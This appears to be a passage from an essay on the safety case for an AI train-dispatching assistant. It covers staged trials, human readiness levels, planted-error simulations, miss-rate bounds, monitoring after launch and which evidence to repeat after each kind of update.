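The one in 100 figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence of how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The assessor also has to consider whether one mistaken specification could have caused errors in both programs. The check can stop only the hazards on its list, so if nobody thought of wrong-direction movements over switch diamond points, as at Denbigh Hall, even a faultless program would allow them.

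Staff may also start to assume that anything on the screen has passed every necessary test. The argument should therefore still hold if the miss rate rises after the check is introduced, as it does in this example.

### Five stages of introduction

A railway can collect the evidence in stages, each exposing people to slightly more risk than the last. It also needs to know whether the staff and their work are ready. Engineers commonly grade the readiness of technology from 1 to 9. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024) describes a matching scale for human use, which became an American standard in 2021. Levels 1 to 3 establish what people will need, levels 4 to 6 test prototypes with increasing realism, and levels 7 to 9 cover real operation.

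The standard is generic, so the match with railway stages below is only one possibility:

| Stage | Evidence | Stop or go back if | Human readiness level to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Broken rules, missed conflicts and late answers over a year of traffic, including disruptions | A plan breaks a safety rule | 4: requirements set, first design tests complete |
| Shadow mode | Data faults and late or missing advice on live traffic | Results fall outside the range seen in replay | 5: staff have tried prototypes on parts of the job |
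| Simulation with planted errors | Miss rate for each kind of error, time per check, workload | The upper bound on the miss rate exceeds the assumed figure | 6: complete design shown in a realistic simulator |
| Limited advisory use | Accepted errors, time left to act, workload, delay on days with and without advice | Dangerous advice reaches a screen, or staff lack time to check | 7, then 8: tested and approved in real work |
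| Wider use | The same measures for each new area | An area no longer meets the stated conditions of use | 9: successful use with systematic monitoring |

Replaying recorded traffic takes few resources and can include the worst days of the year, but the records cover only what followed from the dispatcher's own decisions. Once the software holds a train that actually went first, the recorded positions no longer apply, and a simulator has to generate the positions from then on.

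Shadow mode tests the live data feeds, including the 10-metre freight trains, but it can't confirm that dangerous advice is very rare. In the invented control room, two recommendations in a million are both wrong and potentially harmful. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take 1.5 million recommendations without a dangerous one, or about 1,000 days. A month of shadow mode produces 45,000 recommendations. If none is dangerous, that supports an upper bound of one in 15,000.

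This stage can also make a project look more advanced than it is. The software is running in its real environment, which counts as high technology readiness, but nobody has yet used its advice. Johnsen and Aminoff found a similar gap in an autonomous ferry project. The technology was at readiness level 4 to 5. Despite a good deal of work with users, the project had only partly met the requirements for human readiness levels 1 and 2.

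Dressler and colleagues strongly recommend using both scales for automatic trains. In their ranking exercise, 22 Dutch railway staff ranked a well-functioning system first, followed by user involvement in development and sufficient training. Europe's Rail's *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (2026) also lists workload, trust, procedures, interface design and organisational readiness among the difficulties in its demonstrations.

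Planted errors provide a figure the safety case lacks, the rate at which dispatchers miss errors. Thirteen half-day sessions with eight planted errors each would provide about 100. If dispatchers miss ten of them, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is about 16%, and the safety case should use the higher figure. Even that is slightly optimistic, because errors shown to the same person are not fully independent and people are probably more alert in a test. Finding a simulator may also take time. *Migration Strategy Research Report* (Solera Jimenez, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) identifies a shortage of shared test environments for automated rail technology.

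The mixture of cases in the simulator also affects the result. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for their X-ray tool:

| Type of case | Share in trial | Share in practice | Tool misses | Person misses if tool is right | Person misses if tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

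For each type, they weight the last two columns by how often the tool is right or wrong, then combine the types according to their shares. People miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in practice, only because the trial has more difficult cases. Results from a rail simulator need the same correction if it presents more disruptions than real operations do.

In their example, cutting the tool's misses to a tenth in easy cases lowers the overall figure in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement in difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, even though only one case in ten is difficult. For a dispatching assistant, better advice on crowded or disrupted days may similarly do more for safety than further refining advice that dispatchers hardly need.

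Limited use should begin with a narrow scope, such as train order on one line, while staff still telephone each other. Some uncertainty will remain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a system might start out under less demanding requirements, provided everyone openly treats this as a decision about acceptable risk. Track workers and passengers bear some of that risk, so the supplier and the punctuality department shouldn't decide alone.

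The railway needs to set the stopping rules and the length of each trial in advance. A manager who extends a disappointing trial until the figures look better will eventually get a good result by chance, and the usual statistical bounds will no longer apply.

### Monitoring and updates after launch

Once the software is in regular use, the acceptance rate still can't show whether staff are checking the advice. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on a similar measure, the trend in human take-overs. Response times are more informative. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and the log records an acceptance two seconds after the advice first appeared, the dispatcher did not check it properly. A slow acceptance doesn't prove that the dispatcher did, since they may have been on the telephone.

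Regular simulator sessions can show whether the miss rate still matches the safety case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes auditing whether clinicians and an AI model fail on the same cases. A railway could do the same by giving dispatchers 200 past conflicts without the software's advice and running the software on the same 200. If the dispatchers and the software each get 20 wrong, about two errors should coincide by chance. If 12 coincide, the dispatchers are a much weaker safeguard than their overall score suggests.

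The audit works only where somebody can establish the right answer, and the railway has to repeat it after each relevant update. Not every update needs the same evidence:

| Change | Possible new problem | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable or track data | Missing restriction, unfamiliar traffic | Data checks and replay |
| Priority weights | Some trains wait much longer | Replay, with results for each type of train |
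| Solver version | Different choice between similar plans, or no answer in time | Replay and a short period in shadow mode |
| Retrained forecast | New errors in rare conditions | Argument for the learned part, replay, shadow mode and audit |
| Screen or acceptance step | Staff check less | Simulation with planted errors |

Frequent updates also limit what operating experience can prove. If the supplier releases a new version every month, each one makes only about 45,000 recommendations in the invented control room before it is replaced. The railway can't simply add these months together, because each new version may fail in different ways. An unchanged rule check helps, though Zhao and colleagues note that updating the learned part can change the mix of failures such a check has to catch.

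In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop considers whether safety requires extreme reliability. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, external protection against accidents, combined with repairing faults once they are detected, makes it possible to put an upper bound on the expected number of accidents. This only helps a railway that notices its failures and corrects the faults behind them without adding worse ones.

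Forecasts can drift from actual running times even when the software stays the same, so they need monitoring. The control room can compare the two every week, separately for each line and type of train, since a national average could hide a large error on one branch line. If the difference falls outside the range seen in replay, the software could go back to using timetable running times until engineers find the cause.

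When the tool fails completely, it should clear its old advice from the dispatcher's and signaller's screens at the same moment and show that it has stopped. Staff can then dispatch manually, provided they still practise doing so and their areas are still small enough to manage without the tool. If a railway merges two dispatchers' areas because the software made the work manageable, it no longer has a manual fallback, even if its emergency procedure includes one.

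Dressler and colleagues want railways to identify and report unexpected problems after full introduction. Besides the time and the train numbers, a useful report should preserve the input data, the software version, what each screen displayed, who accepted the advice and how the interlocking responded. Railways should also record requests that the interlocking refused, because each refusal is a warning, without an accident, that bad advice reached the signalling. The supplier should pass relevant findings to every other railway that uses the same software.

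### Too weak or too demanding

One objection is that this kind of safety case is too weak for learned systems. A tidy tree can make thin evidence look complete, and it omits any hazards that nobody thought of. De Donato, Tang and colleagues (2023) say in *Artificial intelligence in railways* that the uncertainty and instability of some AI methods prevent certification under current safety standards. Littlewood and Strigini say that following good development practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable system.

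This objection is convincing when the argument relies on the learned model itself to prevent accidents, but it is much weaker when the case allows for the model sometimes giving dangerous advice and shows what will stop it. The remaining weakness is that the rules and data may be incomplete. Railway engineers are familiar with this problem, but the Cambrian and Denbigh Hall investigations show that it is far from solved.

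Developers may object that these demands would keep useful tools out of control rooms. Waiting for more evidence makes operations less safe if good advice would have prevented some incidents in the meantime. A small railway may also struggle to provide simulators, audits and separate data feeds for software that saves a few minutes a day.

Evidence that safety concerns are the industry's main obstacle to AI is limited. De Donato and colleagues report a 2020 survey of about 60 people from research institutes and railway companies. Researchers saw concerns about safety, dependability and trustworthiness as the greatest barrier to AI. Practitioners were more interested in sharing data and knowledge, and worried that existing railway systems were not digital enough.

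The work needed for the safety case also depends on how much the railway wants to claim. For advice on train order over signalled routes, a year of replayed traffic, a few months in shadow mode and a few dozen simulator sessions could be enough to begin limited use. Advice for degraded operation needs far more evidence, because the interlocking stops fewer of its errors. If the railway withheld that advice at first, it would lose some of the benefit it most wants, but it could still use the rest of the tool.
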